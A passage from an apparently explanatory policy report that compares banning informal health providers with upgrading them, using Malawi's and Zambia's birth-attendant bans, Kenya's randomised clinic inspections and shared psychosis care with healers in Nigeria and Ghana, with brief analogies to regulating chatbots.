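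Uny and colleagues help explain why some women ended up in the second group. In 2013 they interviewed 157 people in three districts, including mothers, attendants, village heads and health workers. Most women agreed that hospitals were safer, since an attendant cannot stitch a wound or arrange a caesarean. But many had no bicycle or money for transport, and some could not afford the food and cloths that a hospital expected them to bring. Others had met rude or absent staff. One woman said that an attendant sits behind the mother and holds her back, while a nurse stays at her desk and shouts "Push! Push!"

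The ban also ended a working link between attendants and clinics. For decades, midwives had trained, supervised and met with attendants, which gave them some contact with the clinics to which they might refer a woman in trouble. The guidelines instead made village heads and community health workers responsible for getting women to clinics, using transport such as bicycle ambulances. Uny and colleagues found that this had largely failed. Village heads could seldom pay for transport and did not know which complications were dangerous, and villagers had come to see them as fine collectors. Some women gave birth alone or on the road to the clinic.

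These interviews cannot show how common such births were, but they give reason to doubt the displacement figures. A woman who has used an attendant in secret and fears a fine has a reason to tell a survey interviewer that her sister delivered the baby. If many did so, the use of attendants fell by less than 15 points, and attendants were present at some of the births that the surveys credited to relatives. By 2016, according to official figures, skilled staff attended 87% of births, traditional attendants 3%, relatives or friends 4%, and nobody 2%.

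### Whether poor clinics were the limit

Godlonton and Okeke found evidence that poor clinic quality explained why newborn deaths had not clearly fallen. Clinics were short of staff and equipment, and two thirds of posts in the public health system were vacant, according to Ngozo. In 2010 Adamson Muula, who taught community health at the Malawi College of Medicine, warned in IRIN's report that hospitals could not cope if even 70% of pregnant women came to them. By 2014 about 90% of women were giving birth in a health facility of some kind.

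The most direct test is *Obstetric Facility Quality and Newborn Mortality in Malawi* (2016). Leslie, Fink and colleagues scored nearly every maternity facility in the country on 25 items, such as staff, supplies and whether it had recently performed emergency procedures. They classed the top quarter as higher-quality and linked the facilities to 6,686 recent births. Only 16% of the health centres and clinics in the sample were higher-quality. Since government health centres handled 59% of the births in facilities, a woman who gave up her attendant for the nearest clinic probably went to a lower-quality one.

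In the raw figures, about 23 newborns per 1,000 died at the better facilities and 13 at the others, because doctors refer the most difficult births to the better ones. To correct for this, Leslie and colleagues used how much farther a woman must travel to reach a good facility than the nearest one. This extra distance affects where she gives birth but should not otherwise affect whether her baby lives, after adjusting for factors such as whether she lives in a town or the countryside. By this method, giving birth in a better facility meant 23 fewer deaths per 1,000 births, or a rate of about 5 instead of 28.

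That effect is huge and probably too large. The estimated 28 deaths per 1,000 at weaker facilities is more than twice what the survey recorded there. The interval around the difference runs from 46 fewer deaths to none, and the estimate applies only to women whose choice depended on distance. When the researchers added scores from observed deliveries, the estimate shrank to 16 fewer deaths, with an interval that included a small increase. Their result supports the economists' explanation but doesn't show how many lives better clinics would have saved.

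*When a Doctor Falls from the Sky* (Okeke, 2021) reports a later experiment in Nigeria that randomly assigned some communities a new doctor, some an additional mid-level health worker, and others nobody. Deaths fell measurably where a doctor arrived but not where a mid-level worker did. The random assignment makes this stronger evidence on cause than the Malawian studies, though it comes from another country and covers more than childbirth. *Hospital delivery and neonatal mortality in 37 countries in sub-Saharan Africa* (Gage, Fink and colleagues, 2021) notes that large increases in facility births have not substantially reduced newborn deaths in that region and South Asia, and suggests that weak primary care clinics may be to blame.

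The ban may have made care in clinics worse by sending them more women than they could handle. Medical Xpress (2013) describes a trial of a programme to improve maternity care in Malawi. During the trial, the share of women giving birth outside clinics fell from about 55% to 25%, but the programme had no measurable effect on mothers' deaths. One of its researchers guessed that clinics had "reached a tipping point and became overwhelmed".

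Another possible explanation is that the ban saved some babies, but too few for the study to detect. Suppose that moving births from attendants to clinics prevented ten deaths per 1,000 births moved. The ban moved about 11% of births, so it would have saved roughly one baby per 1,000 births overall, in a country where about 23 per 1,000 were dying. Household surveys would struggle to pick up so small a change. Both explanations can be true, since poor clinics would make the effect small and therefore hard to detect.

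Clinic quality remains a problem nineteen years after the ban. *Midwives sound alarm over hospital crisis* (Munthali, November 2026) reported that shortages of fuel, water, electricity and supplies were putting mothers and newborns at risk. Two days later, *Mothers at risk in hospitals* (Bongololo, 2026) described the same danger from poor water and sanitation in health facilities.

### Zambia's ban of 2010

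Zambia started training attendants in 1973, but in 2010 it stopped the training and banned them from conducting home births. For *Banning traditional birth attendants from conducting deliveries*, Cheelo, Nzala and Zulu (2016) interviewed all 22 trained attendants in the areas served by three clinics in rural Kazungula district, along with six female traditional leaders. They all knew about the ban, but nobody had officially told them the reason.

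The attendants saw benefits in the ban. They said clinics were cleaner and could call a hospital when something went wrong, and one reported no longer hearing of women dying in labour in the villages. Some were relieved, because neighbours used to blame them when a mother died. But home births continued. Clinics were far away, and a woman who went early had to stay in a shelter near the clinic and feed herself there while her family ate at home. One attendant said that "the old women and relatives are the ones delivering in the community now".

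Attendants in Kazungula said the ban removed those with some training and that the people who took over had none. This is weak evidence of how often that happened, because the attendants had an interest in saying so, and the researchers interviewed no health workers and did not seek out mothers. But it is consistent with what happened in Malawi, where relatives or friends attended a quarter of the displaced births.

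Some Zambian chiefs also fined families 50 kwacha (about $5) or a goat for a home birth. According to *Community Perspectives of a 3-Delays Model Intervention*, fear of the fine persuaded some women to go to a clinic. But when a family brought in a baby born at home, some clinics imposed their own charge and withheld the card that young children need for basic care until the family paid.

### When a ban helps more people than it harms

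Whether displacement does more good than harm depends on a few quantities that can be put into a simple sum. The figures that follow are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for Malawi.

Suppose 1,000 people use an informal provider, and after a ban 500 of them stop and 500 carry on as before. The informal provider gives adequate help to 50% of users, and a professional gives it to 70%. Of those who turn to nobody, 30% manage well enough. Before the ban, 250 of the 500 who will obey it get adequate help. If 75% of those 500 then reach a professional and the rest turn to nobody, 300 get adequate help or manage without it (70% of 375 plus 30% of 125). If only 20% reach a professional, the total is 190.

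| Policy | What people do | Change in the number adequately helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | 375 go to professionals, 125 to nobody | +50 |
| Ban | 250 go to professionals, 250 to nobody | 0 |
| Ban | 100 go to professionals, 400 to nobody | −60 |
| Upgrade from 50% to 60% | All 1,000 stay | +100 |
| Upgrade from 50% to 60% | All 1,000 stay, and 100 more leave professionals to join them | +90 |

The ban breaks even when half of those who leave reach a professional. The general rule is:

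break-even share = (informal provider's rate − rate with nobody) ÷ (professional's rate − rate with nobody)

With the assumed figures, this is (50 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 50%. The share who reach a professional therefore determines whether this ban helps or harms, and the number who obey only changes the size of the effect. If 250 people obeyed instead of 500, the gain of 50 would become 25 and the loss of 60 would become 30.

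The professional's quality matters nearly as much. If professionals gave adequate help to only 55% of people, the break-even share would rise to 80%, so a ban that sent three quarters of leavers to a professional would do slightly more harm than good. With the other figures unchanged, that ban would break even if professionals adequately helped about 57% of people, seven points above the informal provider's rate. That fits Malawi, where about three quarters of the displaced births went to clinics and the benefit was too small to detect. How people fare on their own also matters. If 45% of them managed well enough, a ban would need to send only 20% of leavers to professionals to break even.

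The calculation also assumes that the 500 who ignore the ban get the same care as before. In Malawi, care may have worsened because attendants who worked in secret had lost contact with midwives. If secrecy cut the informal provider's rate of adequate outcomes from 50% to 40%, 50 fewer of those 500 users would have adequate outcomes, which would cancel the gain from the more successful ban.

An upgrade reaches everyone, including people who would have ignored a ban. Each percentage point of improvement helps ten more people out of 1,000, so the result depends almost entirely on how much better the provider gets. The ten-point improvement assumed here, which would help 100 people, is a little generous, since a place on the West Bengal course raised correct treatment by about eight points. If the upgrade improved only half of the care, it would help 50 people, no more than the more successful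 ban. A ban could help 100 only if all 500 people who obeyed it reached a professional.

Drawing people away from professionals does less harm than the West Bengal doctors' objection would suggest. When someone switches from a professional to the upgraded provider, their chance of an adequate outcome falls from 70% to 60%, so 100 switchers would mean ten fewer adequate outcomes, and it would take 1,000 to cancel the benefit. This depends on the assumed gap, and if professionals helped 90% of people, 100 switchers would mean 30 fewer adequate outcomes. People who had been getting no help and now come to the upgraded provider add to the benefit, because their chance of an adequate outcome rises by 30 percentage points.

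Averages of this kind don't show how serious the failures are. An attendant who handles most births well but cannot stop a haemorrhage may score close to a clinic on "adequate help" even though some women die as a result. The calculation also assumes that the people who obey a ban are typical, but in Malawi they probably lived nearer a clinic or could pay for transport. A regulator who wants to keep people from asking chatbots for mental health advice also doesn't know how serious the chatbots' failures are or who would comply.

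Governments can also raise the share of women who reach a professional without banning attendants. According to The Nation's *Reformed TBAs key to maternal health*, a project in Malawi, funded by the Scottish Government through the charity Christian Aid, retrained 55 attendants to send women to clinics. They made 57 referrals among the roughly 1,120 women they reached. Paying attendants may work better. J-PAL's *The Impact of Financial Incentives for Traditional Birth Attendants on Postnatal Care* describes a trial in Nigeria that paid attendants to refer clients for check-ups after birth. Attendance rose by 15.4 percentage points, from 4.4% of clients to about 20%.

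## Kenya: inspecting every clinic, licensed or not

Malawi's ban sent women to clinics that often gave poor care themselves. In Kenya, from November 2016 to December 2017, government inspectors in three counties visited public clinics, licensed private clinics and unlicensed ones, and scored them all against the same checklist. They could recommend closing any that had no licence or failed to improve. Economists call this a minimum quality standard, which combines upgrading with the threat of exclusion by making every provider meet set requirements or face sanctions.

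*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports the first randomised test of a health regulation. Jishnu Das also led the West Bengal trial. The inspected clinics became better equipped and safer on paper, and the average patient paid no more, but officials could not keep unlicensed clinics shut.

### The clinics and the old inspections

The three counties, Kakamega, Kilifi and Meru, have more than 4.5 million people. About 70% of their health facilities are private, but most of these are tiny. A private clinic saw 11 patients a day on average and a public one 49, so the public sector handled 71% of visits. A visit cost patients about $8.40 at a private clinic and $0.70 at a public one, in dollars adjusted for local prices.

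Fifty-three percent of the private clinics had no valid licence. This figure includes clinics whose licence had expired, some of which had qualified staff, unlike West Bengal's village doctors. *How much does effective health facility inspection cost?* (Chege, Wafula and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of a renewal at about $20 and of a new licence at about $150.

Before the reform, eight agencies, each with its own rules, inspected fewer than 5% of private clinics a year and no public ones. In *What Lies Behind Successful Regulation?* (Tama, Khayoni and colleagues, 2021), clinic staff said that these visits felt like police raids and that inspectors commonly took bribes. The government did not have a reliable list of clinics. About a fifth of the 938 facilities on its register had closed, and the researchers found another 379 that were not on it.

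### The checklist and the sanctions

The new checklist has 471 items in 14 sections. Inspectors look for things such as running water, sterile supplies, safe waste disposal, delivery beds, patient records and staff licences. They skip sections on services the clinic doesn't offer. The clinic's score, a percentage of the maximum, determines what happens next. All sections count equally towards it, so a printed instruction sheet on the wall can earn as much as an expensive waste system.

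| Score | Category | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Non-compliant | Immediate closure |
| 11–40% | Minimally compliant | New inspection after 3 months; closure if still in this category at the third inspection |
| 41–60% | Partially compliant | New inspection after 6 months; closure if still in this category at the third inspection |
| 61–75% | Substantially compliant | New inspection after 12 months |
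| Above 75% | Fully compliant | New inspection after 24 months |

Before the reform, 97% of facilities scored 60% or less on these standards, so nearly every clinic in the three counties could in theory have lost the right to operate. The regulators knew this from pilot inspections but insisted on keeping the thresholds.

The ministry also had inspectors enter answers on a tablet that calculated the score in front of the staff, and barred them from inspecting the same clinic twice in a row. Most of the people Tama and colleagues interviewed found the new inspectors fair and helpful, and reports of bribery became rare. World Bank staff oversaw the work closely, though, and two of the interview study's researchers had helped run the inspections.

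### Why the researchers randomised whole markets

Clinics compete, so inspecting one can affect others nearby. If inspectors close a clinic, its patients may go to a neighbour, and if they make one improve, the neighbour may have to improve as well. A trial that assigned clinics one by one would have counted some of these effects as changes in the control group.

Clinics also open and close often. Even in places without the new inspections, 19% of private clinics closed during the trial, and new ones opened. If the researchers had followed only the clinics that survived, they would have missed the new ones and made the policy look better than it was, because weak clinics are more likely to close.

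They therefore grouped all 1,348 facilities into 273 markets, with every clinic within four kilometres of its market's centre. Almost three quarters of patients lived within four kilometres of the clinic they used. The researchers randomly assigned 90 markets to inspections and 96 to inspections plus a public report card, which graded each clinic from A to D. The other 87 carried on as before, with almost no inspections. Clinics in all the markets received the checklist, so any difference between the groups comes from the inspections and sanctions, not from knowing the rules.

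### What the inspections changed

Survey teams scored 1,285 facilities between March and August 2018, three to eight months after the inspections ended. The table combines the two groups of inspected markets.

| Outcome | Control markets | Effect of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, average facility | 35.5% | +5.2 points |
| Safety score, private facilities | 33.5% | +6.3 points |
| Safety score, public facilities | 39.8% | +2.8 points |
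| Safety score, facility used by the average patient | 42.5% | +3.9 points |
| Patients a day, public facilities | 41.1 | +7.8 |
| Patients a day, private facilities | 11.2 | −1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Patients a day, all facilities | 20.8 | +1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Cost of a visit, average facility | $4.07 | +$0.97 |
| Cost of a visit, average patient | $3.14 | +$0.14 (not statistically significant) |
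| Unlicensed private clinics that had closed by the end | 23.8% | +8.9 points |

The rise of 5.2 points is 0.49 standard deviations, enough to lift a clinic from the middle of the ranking to ahead of roughly 69% of the others. But clinics started so low that the average score in inspected markets was still only about 41%. According to the World Bank's *Driving Revolutionary Ideas into Practice*, 51% of facilities in inspected markets were in the bottom categories, compared with 70% in the others.

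The two price figures differ because the first counts every facility equally, while the second gives more weight to those with more patients. Prices rose mainly at small private clinics that few people used. Patients in inspected markets were no richer than patients elsewhere, so there is no sign that the poor stopped seeking care. Visits to public clinics rose by 19%.

Clinics improved most on things that cost money. The share of required items in place rose by 8.6 points for medium-cost supplies such as drip stands and by 7.2 points for equipment, but by only 3.5 points for written procedures. Das and his colleagues had worried that clinics would simply pin up instruction sheets. Completing every item in the cheapest category would have added 34 points to a clinic's score, enough to take the average clinic out of danger.

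The report cards made no detectable difference. Scores rose by 5.4 points in markets with inspections alone and by 4.9 points where inspectors also posted a grade, a gap that could easily be chance. Patient numbers and prices also changed by about the same amount in both. Although the team handed out 65,000 flyers, the share of patients who noticed a report card was only eight percentage points higher than in the control markets. Patients may also have already known enough about clinic quality, since clinics with better scores charged more even before the reform. We can't tell from this whether official approval raises trust, because few clinics earned an A or a B.

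### Where the improvement came from

A market's average safety score can rise because clinics get better, because patients move to better clinics, or because bad clinics close and better ones open. To separate these effects, Bedoya and colleagues weighted each clinic by its share of the market's patients, then compared inspected and control markets on each part. Of the total gain of 3.6 points, 3.1 (87%) came from existing clinics improving, with their shares of patients held constant. Closures of poor clinics contributed about 0.2 points (5%).

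Closures could only have had a small effect, because the clinics that closed had treated under 3% of patients. If a clinic with 3% of a market's patients scored 10 points below its neighbours, closing it and moving its patients to them would raise the average patient's score by 0.3 points. Improving every clinic by four points would raise the average about thirteen times as much.

### Closed clinics came back

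The law required officials to close every unlicensed clinic in the inspected markets. They closed 45% of these clinics at some point, and were more likely to close those with the lowest scores. But by the end, the share that had gone out of business was only 8.9 percentage points higher than in the control markets. Many clinics reopened after the officials left, most of them without getting a licence.

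Clinics that were unlicensed at the start lost an average of 3.1 patients a day, or 43% of their usual number, counting closed clinics as having none. But other unlicensed clinics took on more patients. By the end of the trial, an unlicensed clinic in an inspected market was treating about as many patients as one in a control market. The share of private clinics with a licence rose by an estimated 7.7 percentage points from about half, though this could be chance. The total number of people using unlicensed clinics may therefore have fallen slightly, but the inspections clearly did not eliminate such clinics.

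Tama and colleagues interviewed officials, inspectors and clinic staff about why closures failed. County health officers were supposed to shut a clinic soon after an inspector reported it, but mostly did not. Some complained that nobody paid them for the work or their transport. Others lived near the clinics and feared the owners. One official imagined such a colleague telling visitors from the capital, "you will leave me here in the village", where the owners would come after him. Some county officials owned clinics themselves. Clinic staff also alleged that one health officer took money from them every month.

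The ministry then sent its own coordinator from Nairobi to close facilities. Officials made 385 closure visits in the year and shut 176 facilities, along with many individual departments such as laboratories and pharmacies. The average wait between an inspector's report and a closure was 70 days, although the rules allowed one day. Public doctors and nurses also went on strike for much of 2017, and officials hesitated to close private clinics when the public ones had no staff.

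Delays also meant that only 6% of facilities in the inspected markets went through all three inspections. Most closures were for missing licences, not for failing to improve, so the trial barely tested what happens when officials shut a licensed clinic for poor safety. Bedoya and colleagues suspect that some managers noticed that enforcement was weak.

Kenya could close clinics without cutting people off from care because 88% of the markets, with 98% of the patients, had a public facility. That made closures less dangerous than Malawi's ban, but a closed clinic could easily reopen with one room and some medicines. Building a rival to ChatGPT is much harder, but a small developer can cheaply build a new chatbot on an existing model, so closing one small service might also have only a brief effect.

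### Why better clinics improved most

Bedoya and colleagues predicted each private clinic's risk of closure from its characteristics before the trial. Among the clinics still open at the end, those at low risk gained 7.6 points and those at high risk gained 5.5. If fear of closure had driven the improvements, the high-risk clinics should have gained more. Scores in inspected markets also rose more near the top of the range than near the bottom, especially in markets with 11 or more facilities.

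Their explanation draws on a model of competition that the economist Ronnen published in 1991. In a town with two private clinics, one might be clean, well equipped and expensive, and the other shabby and cheap. Because they are so different, they hardly compete, and each can charge a little extra. If inspectors force the shabby clinic to improve, some patients of the better one will see less reason to pay its higher price. The better clinic's owner can then cut prices or invest to stay ahead. If the owner invests, patients gain at both clinics, even though inspectors put pressure on only one.

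Shapiro's rival 1986 model assumes that patients cannot tell good clinics from bad ones. If that were true, report cards should have helped, and a minimum standard should have raised prices and driven away people who could afford only the cheapest care. None of this happened in Kenya. Private clinics also improved more in markets with more public facilities, which fits the idea that competition mattered.

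Bedoya and colleagues call their account of the mechanism speculative, with good reason. The gap between low-risk and high-risk clinics could be due to chance. Nearly every clinic scored low enough to face closure under the rules, so managers may have feared it even where the real danger was small. Good clinics may also have improved because their staff cared about patients and welcomed inspectors' advice, though Bedoya and colleagues note that earlier programmes offering feedback achieved little.

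Competition also doesn't explain why public clinics improved by 2.8 points, since they do not set their own prices. The researchers suggest that reports from national inspectors gave county politicians reliable evidence of what a clinic lacked. That seems plausible, since the politicians control the funding. Staff at public facilities complained to Tama and colleagues that low scores made them look bad for shortages they could not fix.

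### What the safety score leaves out

The score mostly measures what a clinic has, such as a sink, rather than what its staff do, such as washing their hands. When researchers watched 19,178 encounters between staff and patients, they found no significant change in how well staff followed infection-control practices. At the start of the trial, staff cleaned their hands on only 2% of the occasions that called for it. The trial did not use standardized patients, so unlike the West Bengal experiment, it cannot show whether people with a given illness received the right treatment.

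Nobody knows whether the inspections prevented infections or deaths. Kenya's records don't link deaths to clinics well enough to check, and deaths after an ordinary outpatient visit are rare. Bedoya and colleagues calculate that if society values a life at $50,000, the programme would pay for itself by saving nine lives in about eight million visits. They also calculate that a trial would need over a billion patients in each group to detect a change that small.

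They estimated the benefit from prices instead. Before the reform, patients paid about 7.5 US cents more per visit for each extra point on a private clinic's score. Multiplying that by the gain of 3.9 points and 8.1 million yearly visits gives about $2.4 million, ten times the estimated cost of running the programme. But expensive clinics may differ in other ways that patients value, such as shorter queues or kinder staff. Patients may also pay more for a tidy clinic that is no safer, so the estimate reflects their preferences more than their health.

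### Inspection compared with mentoring

SafeCare, a programme that PharmAccess and its partners run in many African countries, helps clinics work towards similar standards but does not close them. Its assessors score a clinic, write an improvement plan with its staff and return to help them carry it out.

*Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care* (King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues, 2021) tested SafeCare in 237 private and church-run facilities in Tanzania. After about two years, clinics that received the full package scored 4.4 points higher on SafeCare's standards than the control group. Their staff treated standardized patients correctly in 27.0% of visits, compared with 29.2% in the control group, and followed infection-control rules at about the same rate as the control group. The clinics received an average of 3.1 of the five planned mentoring visits,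 and only two of 118 took out a loan to pay for improvements.

*Management, Supervision, and Health Care* (Dunsch, Evans and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 80 public clinics in Nigeria with much more support. A consultant visited every other week for nine months, and a ministry official came in the weeks between. An index of good practices rose by 0.29 standard deviations over that period. Clinics that received only training and a written assessment did not change, much as Kenya's control clinics did not improve after receiving the checklist. A year after the visits stopped, almost all the gains in Nigeria had disappeared. Only 9% of the staff were still there, so it is hard to say whether the effects of the mentoring faded or the people who had learned from it left.

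| | Kenya: inspections | Tanzania: mentoring | Nigeria: mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 1,348 public and private | 237 private and church-run | 80 public |
| Change in meeting standards | +5.2 points overall; +8.8 points in licensed private and non-profit facilities | +4.4 points | +0.29 standard deviations during support, almost nothing a year later |
| Change in observed infection control | Not significant | Not significant | Not measured by watching staff treat patients |
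| Cost per facility | $495 to $607 in the pilot | About $8,000 | Not reported |

Bedoya and colleagues write that the Tanzanian mentoring programme cost 26 to 28 times as much per facility as inspection. They use the expected cost of a national Kenyan scheme, $285 to $309 per facility. Using the pilot's actual cost, the ratio is about 13 to 16. The Tanzanian figure is rough, since King and colleagues divided a five-year grant by the number of clinics enrolled. Neither country's figure includes what clinics spent on repairs and equipment. Kenyan clinics told Chege and colleagues that compliance typically cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, so part of the apparent saving is a cost that the regulator passed on to clinics.

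The Tanzanian trial was also a harder test, because the government had begun inspecting and rating all facilities and threatening to close those that did not improve. Nearly every clinic in the trial was inspected and rated during the study, and scores in the control group rose by 8.7 points. King and colleagues therefore measured what mentoring added to inspection, while the Kenyan researchers compared inspection with almost nothing. Even so, inspection looks like the cheaper way to get clinics to buy equipment and renew supplies. None of the three trials found a reliable way to change how clinicians treat patients.

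There is little sign that the Kenyan gains faded in the first months after the last inspection. In markets surveyed about ten months after it, scores were 7 points higher than in control markets, compared with 4 points in markets surveyed after seven months. The clinics surveyed later had also been in the programme longer and received more inspections, so this comparison does not show what would happen if inspections stopped.

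Kenya planned to extend the inspections to more than 12,000 facilities. The expansion would need about 147 inspectors instead of eight, but not the World Bank staff whose salaries made up 42% of the pilot's total cost. According to Chege and colleagues, the government did not intend to enforce closures in the first years, although skipping them would save only about 1% of the cost. Every inspected market in the trial faced the threat of closure, so nobody has tested whether clinics would improve as much without it.

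## Nigeria and Ghana: pairing healers with clinic staff in treating psychosis

After training, West Bengal's village doctors went back to clinics where no doctor supervised them. In Nigeria and Ghana, researchers instead paid staff from local public clinics to visit every week with medicine and advice, while people with psychosis stayed with the traditional or faith healers their families had chosen. Psychosis often brings hallucinations or fixed false beliefs, and schizophrenia is its best-known form. Gureje, Appiah-Poku and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of collaborative care between traditional and faith healers*, found that after six months the patients visited by clinic staff had clearly milder symptoms than patients whose healers worked alone. Chaining and other harmful practices fell steeply in both groups, which is harder to explain.

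### The healers and why families choose them

Traditional healers include herbalists, who treat with plants, and diviners, who use ritual to look for the cause of an illness. Faith healers are Christians or Muslims who rely on prayer, fasting and religious ritual. Many healers mix these methods, and most who treat mental illness take in patients, often for months. In Ghana, many Christian healers run prayer camps, private institutions led by self-proclaimed prophets. Human Rights Watch (2024), an advocacy organisation, cites a government figure of more than 5,000 prayer camps and traditional healing centres by the end of 2023.

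Hospitals have far fewer places than healers. According to the trial's published plan, *COllaborative Shared care to IMprove Psychosis Outcome (COSIMPO)* (Gureje, Makanjuola and colleagues, 2017), the area in and around the Nigerian city of Ibadan had 12 psychiatrists and about 120 psychiatric beds for 3.2 million people, while healers had about 430 places. Ghana's Ashanti region, with 4.8 million people, had two psychiatrists and 39 beds, while healers there had another 430 places. If the government closed the healers' wards in Ashanti, several hundred people could be looking for those 39 beds.

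Healers would probably attract families even if hospitals had room, because healers share the families' view of what has gone wrong. The Standard's *Ghana's mentally ill trapped between prayer and care* cites a 2022 survey in which 60% of Ghanaians said witchcraft or curses cause mental illness. But it is mainly the relatives who trust healers. They usually decide where a person with psychosis will go, and many patients stay against their will.

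### Chains, fasting and cuts

Some healers chain patients to trees or concrete slabs to restrain them or stop them escaping. Some beat them, make them fast for days, or cut their skin to drain "bad blood", a practice that can spread HIV. Human Rights Watch's *Ghana* (2022) describes visits to five camps and healing centres where staff kept more than 60 people, including children, in chains or cages. In one dark room, 22 men with short chains around their ankles shared a small bucket as a toilet. Lambert, Nantogmah and colleagues (2020) warn in *The treatment of mental illness in faith-based and traditional healing centres* that such treatment can traumatise people and worsen their illness.

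Coercion also happens in hospitals. In 2019, nurses at Accra Psychiatric Hospital told Human Rights Watch that staff still used restraints, isolation and forced medication, though less than before.

### What the clinic staff did

The healers in the trial went on giving herbs, prayers and rituals. Under the plan, patients would "belong to" the healers, and clinic workers would only advise and support. Two workers from the local clinic, usually nurses or community health workers, visited at least once a week and when a healer asked for urgent help, for instance with a violent or suicidal patient.

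Only the clinic workers could prescribe. Their first choice was chlorpromazine, a long-established antipsychotic. They took account of any herbs the healer was giving, watched for side effects and could phone a psychiatrist. They talked to patients and relatives about the illness, and to healers about avoiding harmful practices. They could refer a patient to a health facility only with the healer's consent.

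Healers received two days of training and clinic workers received three, compared with 150 hours for the village doctors in West Bengal. Shared care is still a form of upgrading, but it works mainly by bringing in someone with the skills and legal authority the healer lacks.

### How the researchers tested it

The researchers grouped each public clinic with between one and five nearby healing centres and randomly assigned whole groups, so that shared care in one centre would not affect patients in the comparison group. They assessed 71 groups and dropped 20 because healers had stopped work, clinics had too few staff or clinics declined. Of the remaining 51 groups, 26 received shared care. The trial enrolled 307 adults whom healers had newly admitted, about 84% of them with schizophrenia.

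In the other 25 groups, healers carried on without organised help from the clinic. But the ethics committees would not let the researchers leave patients in these groups exposed to known harms, so the healers also had one day of training on psychosis, harmful practices and human rights, and the clinic workers had two days. The trial therefore compares shared care with brief training alone.

The main measure was the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, an interview-based score that runs from 30 (best) to 210 (worst). Patients needed a score of at least 60 to enter the trial. The assessors who scored them at six months had never met them and did not know which group they were in.

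| Outcome | Shared care | Healers alone, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom score at the start | 107.3 | 108.9 |
| Symptom score at six months | 53.4 | 67.6 |
| Disability score at six months (0 to 144, lower is better) | 52.3 | 61.8 |
| Good or fair engagement in work or housekeeping | 78% | 57% |
| Months as an inpatient | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| Patients who had suffered harmful practices, at the start | 57% | 42% |
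| Patients who had suffered harmful practices, at six months | 9% | 10% |
| Cost per patient over six months | $627 | $526 |

### What the medicine added

After adjustment for differences between the groups, shared care lowered the symptom score by 15.0 points more than training alone (95% interval 8.8 to 21.2). Even the low end of that interval exceeds the 7.5 points that the researchers had decided in advance would matter to patients. Patients in shared care also had less disability. Their stays were shorter, but the difference did not meet the strict test for significance that the researchers had set.

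Patients whose healers worked alone improved by 41 points, which is a large change. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anywhere, because families tend to seek help when a person is at their worst and many episodes of psychosis ease with time. Healers who see most patients get better have good reason to believe in prayer and herbs, as do the families, but without a comparison group they could not know that the patients might have done even better.

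Medication is the most likely reason for the extra gain. Clinic workers prescribed tablets to 64% of the shared-care patients for whom the researchers had records, and 17% received long-acting injections after a specialist's review. Five patients developed movement-related side effects, all of which cleared up. But the trial tested the drugs together with weekly visits and conversations with relatives, so it can't separate their effects. Although shared care did better than healers alone, the trial had no group that went to a hospital instead of a healer, so it doesn't show whether shared care works as well as a psychiatric ward.

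In the trial, clinic workers made 1,480 scheduled visits to patients and only 54 at a healer's request. Healers had less reason to call because the scheduled visits were weekly, but a scheme that relied on them to ask for help would probably have reached fewer patients. A chatbot that only suggests professional help similarly relies on the user to seek it.

### Why chaining fell in both groups

Gureje and colleagues credit the fall in harmful practices to training and close monitoring, and conclude that healers can learn to give up these practices. The shared-care group started with more of them and improved more, but the 15-point difference could be chance (the interval runs from a 32-point advantage to a 1-point disadvantage). Weekly clinician visits therefore had no proven effect on chaining beyond that of a day's training and the researchers' regular presence.

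Patients' discharge may explain part of the fall in chaining. The average stay was about four months, and the assessors saw most patients at home at six months, when a healer could no longer chain them. Healers also most often shackle acutely disturbed patients, and most patients had calmed down by then. Every healer in the trial received some training, so the trial cannot show how far chaining would have fallen without it.

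An earlier Ghanaian trial gives some support to the training explanation. According to *A scoping review to evaluate the efficacy of combining traditional healing*, it combined psychiatric drugs with faith healing in a prayer camp for six weeks. Gureje and colleagues contrast the fall in harmful practices in their own study with the earlier trial's result, and note that the healers in that trial apparently had no such training. If they are right, drugs alone do not stop the chaining of patients.

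The result also differs from West Bengal's, where training did not reduce unnecessary prescribing. Chaining may be an easier habit to change because a healer who stops doing it loses no sales, though he may need more people to watch a disturbed patient.

Ben-Zeev, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Combining mHealth Technology and Pharmacotherapy to Improve Mental Health Outcomes*, tried a similar pairing at one Ghanaian prayer camp. Four healers used a phone app with short videos on calming patients and respecting their rights, while a nurse visited weekly to give medicine. Over eight weeks, patients' time in chains fell from 1.6 days a week to 0.5. The trial had only 17 patients and no comparison group, so it only suggests that the approach is workable. Patients' ratings of their relationship with the healers did not change significantly, but a study this small could easily miss a change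 in trust.

### What it cost

Gureje and colleagues call shared care cost-effective, but this depends on the period measured. In the last three months it cost $247 per patient, including the value of time lost, against $292 for healers alone, though the interval around that difference includes a sizeable extra cost. Over the full six months shared care cost $101 more, or about $7 for each extra point of improvement in symptoms. The total includes training and payments to clinic workers but not the psychiatrists' phone supervision.

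Other features of the trial would be hard to keep up in ordinary practice. Clinic workers received incentives for their visits, and patients got free drugs, which patients in Nigeria normally pay for. All the healers had agreed to take part, but the patients who most need a nurse may be those whose healers would refuse to let one in.

### Ghana's ban on shackling

A week after the trial's last assessment, in October 2017, the head of Ghana's Mental Health Authority announced that it was "illegal to put anyone in chains". The announcement, now known as the 2017 ban, was a promise to enforce the Mental Health Act of 2012, which already forbade cruel and inhuman treatment. Unlike Malawi, which excluded its birth attendants, Ghana banned chaining and let the healers go on treating people.

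The authority had begun that June by freeing 16 people from chains at a prayer camp in Nyankumasi and taking them to a nearby psychiatric hospital. Human Rights Watch (2018) found the camp still free of chains more than a year later. A man who had spent five years chained to a tree there now had his own room. But at Mount Horeb, a camp in the Eastern Region, dozens of people were still in chains. After the authority pressed the camp's leaders, they promised to stop chaining people.

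Neither success lasted. By 2022 staff at Nyankumasi were chaining people again. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that when researchers arrived at Mount Horeb the next year, one overheard a staff member telling colleagues to "clean things up". They then found chains on the floor and a 19-year-old woman still in chains. At another camp they found nine people chained. Early in 2026 a security source at one of the camps told The Standard that staff still chained patients but hid them from visitors.

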